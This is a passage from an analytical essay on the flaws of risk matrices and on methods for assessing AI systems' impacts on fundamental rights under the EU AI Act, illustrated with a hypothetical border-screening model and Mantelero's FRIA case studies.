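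Multiplying ranks also gives a misleading measure of how much safeguards reduce risk. The officers' check cuts the number of people wrongly held by 90% but lowers the score by only a fifth, from 15 to 12. Limiting inspections to a short interview then lowers it from 12 to 8. If each severity step also represents a tenfold change, both safeguards reduce the risk by the same factor, yet the first lowers the score by three points and the second by four. An authority that chose safeguards by points per euro could easily fund the wrong one. Cox warns more generally that nobody can allocate resources effectively from a matrix's categories alone.

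On tenfold scales, the simple correction is to add the ranks. Each rank then works like a logarithm, so adding ranks is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. The Ministry of Defence reproduces a shipping safety matrix that does this and treats the sum as the logarithm of the risk. In the first example, the sums are 6 and 5, which puts the risks in the right order, and the two border safeguards each subtract one point. But addition is correct only if the steps are equal multiples. The authority defined its likelihood bands that way but never defined how much worse detention is than a search, so the gaps on its severity axis could be any size.

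Some scores include a policy choice that their users may not notice. In a US Army grid that Wall reproduces, the cell values equal 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the severity rank. One step of severity therefore counts as much as one and a half steps of likelihood. This weighting may be sensible, but Wall found no reason given for it.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Matrices are also common in the oil and gas industry, where losses are often in dollars and therefore easier to check. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They searched the industry's database for papers on risk matrices, found 527, and dropped the 120 published before 2000. Of the rest, 68 both recommended matrices as best practice and showed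 one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30.

Most of the 30 had inconsistent colours, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones. They also suffered from range compression, particularly in the top band, which usually has no upper limit. On a grid whose worst category starts at $20 million, a loss of that size gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout in 2010. The border authority's top band starts at 10,000 people and also has no upper limit, so the model would get the same rating for wrongly holding a million travellers a year as for wrongly holding 50,000.

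Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also described three faults that they believed nobody had documented before. One is that reversing the direction of the numbering can change which hazard ranks as worse when ranks are multiplied, although the direction should make no difference. In 25 of the papers a higher number meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower number did. If 1 becomes the worst rank and 5 the mildest, the hazard above that scored 5 still scores 5 (5 times 1), but the one that scored 6 now scores 12 (4 times 3). Because a lower score now means a worse risk, the first hazard moves ahead of the second.

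The rankings are also unstable. The reviewers kept the first band on each axis fixed and varied a multiplier that set the width of the others. In most versions the ranking of the risks changed with the multiplier, and small changes to it could have large effects. The last fault is that matrices distort scale. The reviewers measured this with a "lie factor", which compares how large a difference looks on the grid with how large it is in expected losses, but they could not calculate it for any of the 30 papers because none gave enough numbers. On a five-by-five grid with tenfold steps, the risk in the top corner is 100 million times that in the bottom corner, but multiplying the ranks gives a ratio of only 25 to 1.

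### Which event the likelihood describes

All of this assumes that each hazard has one likelihood, but the assessor has to decide which event the likelihood refers to, and that choice can move the rating by several rows. Gasiola and colleagues show that the AI Act leaves this open. The Act defines risk by the probability of "an occurrence of harm", which could mean harm from a particular use of the system or harm from any use during the year. A particular use is usually unlikely to cause harm, even when it is close to certain, as it often is, that some use will do so during the year.

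At a 90% clearance rate, the border model leads to about 5,000 wrongful inspections among ten million arrivals. The table keeps severity at moderate and uses probability bands that fall in tenfold steps from 10%, as the US military's bands initially do.

| Event | Probability | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller is wrongly held on a given crossing | 0.05% | Unlikely (2) | Medium (6) |
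| Someone who crosses 100 times is wrongly held at least once | About 5% | Likely (4) | High (12) |
| At least one traveller is wrongly held during the year | Almost 100% | Almost certain (5) | Extreme (15) |

All three probabilities describe the same model with the same officers. An authority that wanted a medium rating could choose the first row without making a false statement. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a provider or deployer picks whichever interpretation suits it. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

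Some events are still better choices than others. The third row is nearly useless for judging safeguards, because even if the authority reduced wrongful inspections from 5,000 a year to five, the chance that at least one person would be wrongly held in a year would still be above 99%. The authority's annual count of people harmed does fall when safeguards improve and, unlike the first row, also rises with traffic.

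The count does not show how the harm is distributed. The 5% figure is calculated as if each crossing were independent, but a model that scores travel history and watch-list matches will tend to flag the same people again. The 5,000 inspections could fall on 5,000 different travellers, or on 500 people held ten times each. In the second case, the probability would be close to one for those 500 and close to zero for everyone else. The authority could find out by counting how many wrongly held travellers it had held before.

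Entries in a register can also be too narrow. The Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which an assessor divides one safety issue into several accidents that each appear to carry less risk. If the border authority made a separate entry for each of ten airports, with 500 people wrongly held at each, every entry would have a likelihood rating of "possible" and a score of 9. Ten medium ratings would replace one high rating without any change at the border. The authority still needs separate entries for searches, detentions and refusals, but it should add up the people affected by each type of harm across all airports before rating it.

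A risk matrix offers no way to combine its entries. An international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists this as a limitation because no number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. A matrix therefore cannot produce the judgement of overall residual risk that Article 9 requires.

The probability of rare harms is also hard to estimate, because an assessor may have no cases to count. Gasiola and colleagues note that estimating probability purely from past frequency assigns zero to any event that has never appeared in the data, which rewards organisations for collecting little data. Suppose the authority reviewed 300 wrongful inspections and found that none led to a wrongful refusal of entry. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and 1% of 5,000 is 50 people a year. The cautious course is to enter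 that upper figure until a larger review supports a lower one.

### How people read a matrix

The officials who approve a system may see only the finished grid. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well people read such grids in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, using matrices modelled on the UK's National Risk Register. Each likelihood band in that register is about five times higher than the one below, from under 0.2% to over 25%, but the axis labels ran from 1 to 5.

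In the first experiment, 1,426 people, representative of the UK population by age and sex, saw two hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a paragraph of text. Participants did well on simple questions, such as which risk was more likely, with average scores between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. They did much worse on 18 harder questions, such as which of two flood defence projects had reduced likelihood more. The average was 7.6 with the standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, with an average of just 7.75.

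In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, some participants saw axes numbered 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The average score on the harder questions was 7.6 with the ordinary numbers and 10.4 with the others. Most of the improvement remained after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the axis. Participants who saw the best version, which also had growing cells and explanations on the axes, averaged 11 out of 18. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge team behind the study, reports that the 2020 edition of the register adopted the new cell shape.

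The mistake is easy to make with the border grid, because two one-row moves can look identical but spare very different numbers of people. Moving the harm down from the top row spares 45,000 people if the number wrongly held falls from 50,000 to 5,000. Moving it from "possible" to "unlikely" might spare 450, if the number falls from 500 to 50. The participants in these experiments were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, and trained officials may do better. However, Sutherland and colleagues note that regulations often require people who rarely use matrices to produce them.

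Colouring the cells may also bias decisions. In *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?*, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) found preliminary evidence that people favour measures that move a risk into a different colour, even when another option would do more good. The effect was not consistent across levels of impact. According to the Winton Centre's leaflet, highly numerate people were the most prone to it. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. For the border authority, the bias would favour raising the clearance rate from 79% to 81%, because that changes the colour, over raising it from zero to 50%, which is far more useful but leaves the colour the same.

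### How much of the criticism the defence answers

Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but defends them mainly as an aid to meetings. They prompt a thorough discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. They also keep a workshop focused, bring some consistency to priorities and direct decision-makers to the largest risks. The Ministry of Defence similarly argues for an early, coarse sift to show where more detailed analysis is worthwhile.

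None of the proofs concerns the claim about discussion. A group that argues over whether a wrongful search is moderate or major may learn something whatever number it writes down. But the claim lacks evidence. Like Pickering and Cowley, Cox found little research on whether matrices improve decisions, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do. Sutherland and colleagues tested whether people understood a grid. They did not test whether meetings that used one reached better decisions than meetings that used a plain list of harms and estimates.

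The case for using risk matrices to sort risks quickly is stronger. In a grid that meets weak consistency, red risks are always larger than green ones, so the grid can separate the extremes. In the blood data, the ratings and the calculated risks agreed for all 12 real infections. Sorting fails in the middle of the grid, where most residual ratings will end up because safeguards lower the ratings of harms that started at the top.

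Talbot also replies to Cox that the criticisms apply to poorly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. This is partly right. On a five-by-five grid with multiplied ranks and Cox's line of hazards, many of the reversals disappear, but some remain. The largest risk on the line, at 0.375 on both axes, scores 4 and is rated low, while a smaller one with probability 0.54 and severity 0.21 scores 6 and is rated medium. Range compression doesn't depend on the two-by-two grid either. In Talbot's own example, five risks rated medium have expected losses from $9,000 to $10 million, and another with an expected loss of $90,000 is rated high.

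Better scales help more than extra cells. If both axes rise in tenfold steps and the assessor adds the ranks, risks in one cell can still differ by up to a factor of 100, and a risk with a sum of 6 can be nearly ten times larger than one with a sum of 7. When two sums differ by at least two, the risk with the higher sum is always larger. The authority can therefore treat neighbouring sums as ties and compare the underlying estimates. This does not work for open-ended bands such as "more than 10,000", which need an upper limit or a written estimate. If the lowest band starts above zero, Cox's ban on red cells along the edges no longer applies, but the ban on red cells next to green ones still does.

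The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the grid to show uncertainty. For the border model, these would run from 2,800 to 8,700 people, the range consistent with a test in which officers cleared 90 of 100 wrong flags.

Even a redesigned matrix is unsuitable for deciding whether a residual risk is acceptable. The Ministry of Defence considers matrices good for comparing issues within one system but ineffective for understanding absolute risk. It advises against using them to check whether a system meets a quantitative target, or as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. Acceptance is a judgement about absolute risk, because the authority has to decide whether, for example, 5,000 wrongful inspections a year are too many. A border model that can lead to detention or refusal is also a high-consequence system. A rating can reasonably determine how senior the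 reviewer should be, and the Ministry allows this use.

Krisper would replace matrices with a quantitative method. Assessors estimate a plausible range for each factor, run simulations across those ranges and compare the resulting distribution of losses with what the organisation will tolerate. This avoids ranks and bands, though Krisper accepts that a numerical model can also leave out an important factor, and whoever builds the model would still have to choose which event to assess. The border authority could adopt half of the method immediately, because it already has an estimate, with a range, of how many people it wrongly holds. It gains nothing by converting that estimate into a 4. It has no such estimate for severity, which it describes only in the words of its five bands.

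## Why harms to rights resist scoring

A traveller who waits three hours while an officer reads the messages on their phone loses time and privacy. The border authority can time the wait, but many lawyers argue that it can't score the loss of privacy, and that anyone who tries misunderstands what a right is. They raise several objections, some much stronger than others.

### Two approaches to protecting rights

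A rights-based approach sets rules that apply however small the risk. Under the principle of data minimisation, for example, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs. The border authority is therefore not allowed to copy a phone's contents in case they prove useful later, even if a leak is very unlikely. Under a risk-based approach, the organisation estimates the harm its activity might cause and matches its precautions to the estimate. Gellert's *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* describes the risk-based approach as replacing principles like data minimisation with tools for weighing the benefits and harms of each operation. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, kept the principles and also made organisations assess risks to people's "rights and freedoms".

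In *A risk to a right?*, a paper on the proposal for that law, van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016) warned that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. They also raised the possibility that the new assessments might themselves endanger privacy. In an earlier conference paper, Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2014) had argued that the results would depend on who chose the methods and whose knowledge counted.

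The AI Act reopened the dispute over whether regulation should be based on risk or on rights. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the Act protects human rights less effectively because it moves away from the rights-based approach. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers considers risk-based regulation the right approach to AI but criticises the Act for departing from it in important provisions.

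### Whether a right can be partly violated

One objection is that an authority either respects a right or violates it, whereas a score has degrees. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave call fundamental rights "moral boundary markers". If a right marks a boundary, a violation with a low score is still a violation, and safeguards that make it milder don't make it permissible. Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025) take up Yeung and Bygrave's phrase in their critique of the FRIA in *Governing AI Through Assessment*. They worry that the FRIA seems to presuppose that an authority may interfere with rights as long as it "manages" the effects.

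Mireille Hildebrandt, another legal scholar, bases a similar argument on case law. According to COHUBICOL's summary of her talk, *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach*, the EU's Court of Justice looks for violations, which can be established without proof of harm. If border officers searched phones without a legal basis, but so quickly that travellers barely noticed, the searches would count as insignificant on the authority's severity scale even though they were unlawful.

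Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, reply by separating violations from interferences. An interference is any act that limits a right, and it becomes a violation only if it fails the legal tests. Interferences range from trivial to extreme, even if violations may be a yes-or-no matter. Their example is staring at someone in a crowd, filming them there, filming them in their living room through an open window, and filming them on the toilet. Each act interferes more seriously with private life than the last, and at some point a judge would find a violation.

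Courts have to grade interferences in this way before they can reach a verdict. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice considered laws that made telecoms companies store data on everyone's calls and locations. It held that the interference was so serious that only the fight against serious crime was capable of justifying it. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police wanted the names of people who had activated SIM cards in a stolen phone. The Court considered this a much less serious interference, which the investigation of ordinary crime could justify. Malgieri and Santos also quote a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court described its task as "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

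Interferences with rights can be more or less serious, even though each is either lawful or unlawful. Speed is likewise a quantity, even though a driver is either over the limit or not. But a low score doesn't show that an interference is lawful. A slight interference can be unlawful if there is no reason for it, and a serious one can be lawful if the reason is strong enough and nothing milder would work.

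It is also unclear what "likelihood" means for a violation. Malgieri and Santos discuss a proposal by Yeung and Bygrave to treat a risk to rights partly as legal uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a new practice would count as a violation. The border authority can estimate how many people it will wrongly inspect but may not know whether a court would accept phone searches prompted by a computer's score. Malgieri and Santos object that the proposal gives assessors little to work with beyond how closely a practice resembles a clear violation. The proposal also makes the form ambiguous, because an official who writes "unlikely" could mean that few searches will happen or that the department's lawyers expect to win. The authority should record the two estimates separately.

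### Rights with no common unit

The next objection is that different rights share no unit, so a gain in one can't cancel a loss in another. Suppose the border model lets officers shorten the ordinary passport check by 30 seconds for the 9.95 million travellers it doesn't flag. That saves them about 83,000 hours a year. If 5,000 people are wrongly kept in the inspection room for three hours each, they lose 15,000 hours, leaving a net saving of 68,000. However, the people who gain aren't the people who lose, and those in the inspection room also lose privacy, which the time saved by other travellers can't restore.

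Economists often convert different harms into money. Gasiola and colleagues think this works for some rights, such as property, but is alien to others, such as freedom of expression. They note that the European Commission said in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts award damages for intangible harms, but damages compensate someone for a wrong that has already happened, and paying them doesn't make it lawful to repeat the wrong. In *Bindl v Commission*, for example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU.

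Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking harms instead of pricing them. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it ranks the two interests. If courts prefer interest A to B in one case and B to C in another, researchers could gradually work out how much weight courts give each interest. Several scholars have proposed ranking scales with levels such as low, medium and high.

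Ranking is enough for some purposes. An assessor can say that detention is worse than a short interview without knowing how much worse. Comparison is easiest within a single right. Reading one private letter is a smaller intrusion than reading five years of someone's diaries (an example Malgieri and Santos take from Yeung and Bygrave). But a ranking can't show how many short interviews equal one detention. How a court ranks two rights also depends on the facts of the case. Data protection may outweigh business freedom when a company sells medical records and be outweighed by it when a shop keeps its customers' invoices, so there is no fixed order of rights for researchers to find.

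Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, therefore avoid a total score. They propose that assessors describe the situations in which a system might operate, from general to specific, and identify the legal duties and rights at stake in each. Assessors would resolve conflicts between rights through a proportionality analysis. The conclusion is "defeasible", meaning that it holds until someone presents a stronger argument or a relevant exception. This method lets assessors state reasons that a number would hide, though two careful assessors could still disagree. The objection about units rules out adding up harms to different rights or offsetting them against benefits, but it doesn't prevent an authority from ranking harms to decide which to address first.

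### Interferences that are certain and intended

A risk may or may not happen, but some interferences with rights are certain because they are the purpose of the system. To score ten million arrivals, the border model has to process the travel history and watch-list matches of all ten million, including the 99.5% it never flags.

Suppose the authority now wants to photograph every arrival and store a biometric template of each face for five years. The likelihood is "almost certain" by design. An assessor who rates severity by delay would call the harm insignificant, because the camera delays nobody, and score it 5, or medium. An assessor who considers lasting biometric records a major harm would score it 20, or extreme. No safeguard could then reduce the likelihood without ending the programme, because its purpose is to collect the templates. The authority cannot determine from either score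 whether it is allowed to go ahead.

The appropriate tool is the proportionality test. The authority would have to show that the programme serves a legitimate aim, that storing faces helps to achieve it, that no less intrusive measure would do, and that the benefit justifies the intrusion. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires a basis in law and respect for the essence of the right. A matrix is worst at dealing with the question of less intrusive measures, because it rates only the option that someone has entered. The authority might achieve the same aim by comparing each face with the passport photograph and deleting the template straight away, but the matrix would not include this alternative unless someone added it.

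This objection still holds in full, but only for the interference that the authority intends. A leak of the stored templates, a wrong match, or a later decision to give the data to another agency is uncertain, so the authority can reasonably enter each in its register as a risk. But a long list of well-managed secondary risks may be accepted in place of a justification for the programme itself. Masai and colleagues make a related criticism of the FRIA, arguing that it examines how a deployer uses a system but not whether society should accept the purpose.

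### Absolute rights and the "real risk" threshold

A state may limit most rights if it can justify doing so, but Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception. The leading authority on how this applies to expulsion is *Saadi v Italy*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on Italy's plan to deport a Tunisian man it considered a terrorist threat. The Court held that a state may not expel anyone who would face a "real risk" of such treatment in the receiving country, and that it may not weigh this risk against its reasons for the expulsion.

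Human rights law uses probability in deportation cases as a threshold for each person. Once there are substantial grounds for believing that someone faces a real risk of ill-treatment, the state must not send them back, whatever it would gain by doing so. The United Kingdom, intervening in a case before the European Court of Human Rights, suggested that dangerous people should have to show that ill-treatment was "more likely than not". According to a summary by the legal database Lexploria, the Court answered that someone's dangerousness doesn't make them any less likely to suffer harm after deportation, so it can't justify a higher standard of proof. The United States does use the "more likely than not" test for torture when it applies the UN Convention against Torture. A person with a 30% chance of being tortured could therefore fail the American test and pass the European one.

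Returning five people a year to persecution scored only medium on the border authority's grid. If those five people face a real risk of torture, the authority must not return any of them, whatever the rating or the benefits of the model.

A probability averaged over a group isn't enough to decide whether a particular person can be returned. Suppose the authority refuses entry to 1,000 people from one country and estimates that 1% of them would face torture on return. All 1,000 might have a 1% chance each, or ten of them, perhaps known opponents of the government, might be almost certain to be tortured while the others are safe. In the second case the authority must not return those ten, but the 1% figure doesn't identify them. A suitable safeguard is a rule outside the matrix that anyone who says they fear return sees an asylum officer, regardless of the model's score.

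The ban doesn't require a state to close its border just because an officer might make a mistake. An authority still needs to estimate how often its process fails to recognise people in danger, so that it can improve the process. But it can't offset those failures against shorter queues or captured impostors.

Governments have recently pressed for a more flexible reading of Article 3. In March 2026, Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog on the Court's case law, reported that a Council of Europe committee had revived arguments from two 2012 judgments in a draft political declaration. Under these arguments, which had almost disappeared from later cases, the ban is less strict when the ill-treatment would happen abroad. The 46 member states adopted the declaration in Chişinău in May. According to *Soft Words, Hard Borders* (Jha, 2026), the declaration creates no new obligations, does not amend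 the Convention and, strictly speaking, does not change the law.

The European Court of Human Rights' judgments in *A.R. and Others v. Poland, H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* (2026) and a companion case on Lithuania, which the Grand Chamber delivered on 24 November, are more significant. Heri (2026), in *On Instrumentalizing Migration*, describes them as a trilogy on "instrumentalized migration", the practice of steering migrants towards a neighbour's border to put pressure on that neighbour. The three governments accused Belarus of doing this. According to Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026), the Court found that summary returns in this context breach the ban only if applicants had "evident personal vulnerabilities" or could demonstrate a real and immediate threat to life or a risk of ill-treatment.

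Amnesty International calls the judgments a devastating blow to the absolute prohibition of torture, but by Amnesty's own description, someone who demonstrates a risk of torture still has protection. The judgments seem to change how much a person must show, which is serious at a fence where officers may turn people back within minutes. That change would not allow an authority to weigh a demonstrated risk of torture against the benefits of a return.

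### How averages hide unequal burdens

The border model wrongly flags 0.5% of travellers before any officer reviews the flags. That average could hide very different rates for different people. For example, the model could wrongly flag members of one group, who make up 10% of travellers, at four times the rate of everyone else.

| | Travellers | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1,000,000 | about 15,400 | 1.54% |
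| Everyone else | 9,000,000 | about 34,600 | 0.38% |
| All travellers | 10,000,000 | about 50,000 | 0.50% |

The group makes up a tenth of travellers but receives about 31% of the wrong flags. If each crossing were independent, a member who crossed the border 20 times a year would have a 27% chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with 7% for anyone else who crossed as often. The grid would show the same red cell if the model treated everyone alike.

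In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains how such gaps arise without anyone intending them. In the 1980s, a British medical school trained a program on its past admissions decisions to sort applications. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because staff had done so in those decisions. Training data can also come from a skewed sample. Police who concentrate on one neighbourhood will record more crime there, and a system trained on their records may send them back to find still more. A border model trained on past inspections could similarly learn to treat travellers of a certain nationality as suspicious only because officers had searched them more often.

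No single score can represent both the total harm and the inequality between groups, and reducing the total can make the inequality worse. If engineers halved the wrong flags on everyone else and changed nothing for the group, the total would fall from 50,000 to about 32,700. The group's share would rise from 31% to 47%, and its members would be eight times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The authority could instead equalise the rates by raising everyone else's wrong-flag rate to 1.54%, but this would raise the total to about 154,000.

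The right to non-discrimination concerns the gap in error rates between groups. A fourfold difference doesn't automatically make the model unlawful, but the authority would have to justify it, and a low overall error rate would be no defence. The authority can report results by nationality relatively easily because nationality appears in the passport. Reporting them by ethnicity or religion is harder because the authority may not record this information and might have to collect it in a separate study.

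Harm can be unequal even when rates are equal. An afternoon's delay may make one traveller miss a dinner and another a job interview, and a refugee who was interrogated in their home country may find a routine search terrifying. Masai and colleagues note that groups such as migrants, children, poor people and people with disabilities often bear a disproportionate share of the consequences of AI, and that Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult them. An expert who rates the severity of an inspection for a typical traveller could miss these differences.

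### Three readings of "combination"

The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't explain how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues add that the Commission has presented no method for calculating risk in its original impact assessment or later guidelines. They compare three readings of the definition and defend a mixture of two, which they believe reconciles rights with quantification.

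The simplest reading of "risk" in the Act is expected risk, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, then added up over all harms. Gasiola and colleagues criticise this reading for playing down rare but extreme harms. They also argue that it can't be what the Act means, because the Act prohibits some uses without any calculation of probability. For example, it bans police from using face recognition and similar systems to identify people in public places in real time, with some exceptions.

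The second reading is a balancing analysis. It starts from the expected risk of the unregulated system and then considers the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The lawmaker then chooses the lightest category of regulation that brings the balance to an acceptable level. This helps explain the Act's exceptions. For example, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but permits them for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion on the worker may be the same.

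In the third, severity-first reading, a regulator sets aside systems below a severity threshold before estimating any probabilities. A probability-first regulator would do the reverse. The order wouldn't matter if both regulators only applied one threshold for severity and another for probability, because the same systems would pass both. It matters when the first threshold determines which systems reach a test that combines severity and probability.

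The following example uses four invented systems, each with one possible harm. Severity runs from 0 to 100, and a system counts as high-risk if severity multiplied by probability is above 1. The severity-first regulator initially drops any system with a severity below 20, and the probability-first regulator drops any system with a probability below 10%.

| Harm | Severity | Probability | Product | Expected risk only | Severity-first | Probability-first |
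|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interview | 5 | 40% | 2.0 | High | Dropped | High |
| Phone search | 30 | 15% | 4.5 | High | High | High |
| Detention | 60 | 3% | 1.8 | High | High | Dropped |
| Return to persecution | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | Not high | Examined, but not high | Dropped |

The regulator that considers severity first regulates detention and ignores interviews, while the one that considers probability first does the opposite. Considering severity first also ensures that someone examines the system that could return people to persecution. But this is not enough if the second test still multiplies severity by probability, because that system then escapes regulation anyway.

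Gasiola and colleagues deal with this by making probability secondary to severity. They argue that an interference with the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose, which can justify a ban. If such an interference proves very unlikely, the system may move from prohibited to high-risk, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements. They see the same order in Annex III, which lists uses with severe effects and then lets providers argue that a particular system poses no significant risk. Malgieri and Santos also put severity first, arguing that an assessor has to know what the harm is before estimating how likely it is. Putting severity first is a plausible interpretation of the Act, but the Act's definition of risk doesn't give either factor priority, and some of its bans depend on whether harm is reasonably likely.

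Gasiola and colleagues argue that rights and risk scoring are compatible mainly because lawmakers can't avoid grading. Unless every AI system is to face the same rules, someone has to decide which ones need more regulation, and the Act does this according to their risk to rights. This is a good reply to the view that rights and risk scores are unrelated, and it works best for classification, where the result determines which duties apply. Gasiola and colleagues also suggest that the appropriate level of regulation helps to justify the interference with rights, which is close to the assumption that Masai and colleagues criticise. But a border authority can comply with every duty for high-risk systems and still run a programme that fails the proportionality test.

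The balancing analysis also needs a way to compare harms with benefits, and ranking them does not show how to weigh a loss of privacy against a shorter queue. No balance could permit sending someone back to a real risk of torture. The claim that rights admit no degrees therefore fails, but the objections about units, intended interferences and absolute rights still hold. The border authority should therefore use scores to decide which uncertain harms to tackle first, with separate figures for each group of travellers. Whether it may process everyone's data at all and whom it may send back are legal questions that it has to answer separately from the grid.

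## Assessment methods built for fundamental rights

Lawyers and public bodies have designed several assessments specifically for fundamental rights. Most are still based on how likely and how severe a harm is. They differ in whether they use numbers, which ratings they combine, and whether they can end with a decision not to use the system.

The main example of an assessment method built for fundamental rights comes from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the method. A working group at the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) then tried it on four systems. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) contains the tables and case studies. APDCAT (2025) reports that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country use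 the model as a reference. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that is not official EU guidance, presents a version for researchers applying for EU funding.

### Four ratings for each right

The Catalan version starts with a questionnaire about the system, the rights it could affect, the existing controls and the people the assessors should consult. The assessors then give each affected right four ratings, each low, medium, high or very high.

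| Rating | What it measures | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Unlikely or very unlikely | Very likely |
| Exposure | How much of the population subject to the system it could harm | Few people or very few | Almost everyone |
| Gravity | How badly it would affect people's use of the right | Minor harm | Serious or even irreversible harm |
| Effort | How hard it would be to overcome the harm | No real difficulty, such as time spent correcting a record | Impossible to overcome, such as lasting illness or death |

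Three lookup tables combine the ratings. The first combines probability and exposure into likelihood, the second combines gravity and effort into severity, and the third combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right. Each result is one of the same four levels. Mantelero and colleagues chose four because assessors tend to drift towards the middle of a scale when there is one, and because four levels give more attention to high risks without dividing the low ones too finely.

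The assessment gives each right its own result. Mantelero and colleagues reject any overall result, arguing that a low impact on data protection and a high impact on free expression do not make a medium impact. Assessors may compare rights to decide which to deal with first, but a good result for one right cannot make up for a bad result for another. The note for researchers keeps both rules. Rijo (2026) reported in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the note uses four levels, without numbers or averages across rights.

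These choices remove two faults of ordinary matrices. There are no rank numbers to multiply, and assessors do not offset one right against another. Splitting severity into gravity and effort is also useful because the form can then record when a harm has become easier to overcome, for example when a benefits office restores a wrongly stopped payment within two days.

However, range compression gets worse, because four ratings with four levels each can combine in 256 ways and the tables reduce these to four results. The wording is also as vague as on most grids. A harm has medium probability if it "may occur", which is true of nearly any harm an assessor would list.

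### One right before and after mitigation

The first case study concerns a platform that predicts which university students are likely to drop out, so that tutors can help them. It learns from past students' records and uses information from schools, enrolment forms and current results. The assessors found that it could affect four rights. One is non-discrimination, because a model trained on past students' records can repeat past bias.

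They rated the probability of discrimination as medium, since the relevant variables had limited weight in the model. Exposure was very high because the platform would score every student. Together, these two ratings gave a high likelihood. Gravity was medium because a misleading early warning could lead staff to treat a student unfairly. Effort was also medium because a student's classification would change as they progressed. Severity was therefore medium, and so was the overall impact.

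The assessors then listed three safeguards: periodic checks on whether the data produced discriminatory profiles, on the criteria for profiling students, and on the model itself. With these in place, they lowered the likelihood from high to medium. Severity stayed at medium, and the overall impact was medium again.

The other rights show the same problem.

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall impact |
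|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Medium, still medium | Medium, then low | Medium, then low |
| Private and family life | Very high, then high | Low, still low | Medium, still medium |
| Data protection | High, then medium | Medium, still medium | Medium, still medium |
| Non-discrimination | High, then medium | Medium, still medium | Medium, still medium |

The assessors judged that their safeguards brought an improvement for all four rights, but the overall impact changed for only one. An official who read only the last column would conclude that most of the safeguards had no effect.

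The discussion seems to have been more useful than the tables. While working on the case, the participants restricted individual predictions to tutors and gave teachers only totals for their classes. They removed the students' view of the dashboard, where a red warning might have caused anxiety, and decided not to use health data. This gives some support to Talbot's defence of matrices as aids to a meeting, although the participants might have made the same changes with only the questionnaire.

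### One measure that lowers both axes

A much larger fall appears in the third case study, on a tool that reads medical images to predict how cancer patients will respond to treatment. The developers planned to train it on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries and then test it elsewhere, including at centres in Asia, Africa and South America. Because images can differ between ethnic groups, the assessors feared that the tool would be less accurate outside Europe. They rated the likelihood, severity and overall impact on non-discrimination as very high.

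Their only proposed measure was to expand the training data so that no relevant group was underrepresented. They expected this to reduce both probability and effort from high to low. Likelihood and severity fell from very high to medium, and the overall impact fell by two levels, to medium.

Better data could make errors less common, but it is less clear why it would make an error easier to overcome for a patient who had already received the wrong treatment. The assessors had based the original effort rating on the work of adjusting or retraining the algorithm, which falls on the developers. The method, however, defines effort by what the affected person has to overcome, such as stress, lost money and worsening health. In the fourth case study, a voice assistant for older people, the assessors made the same substitution, rating effort partly by how much work it would take to adapt the assistant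 to users with speech difficulties.

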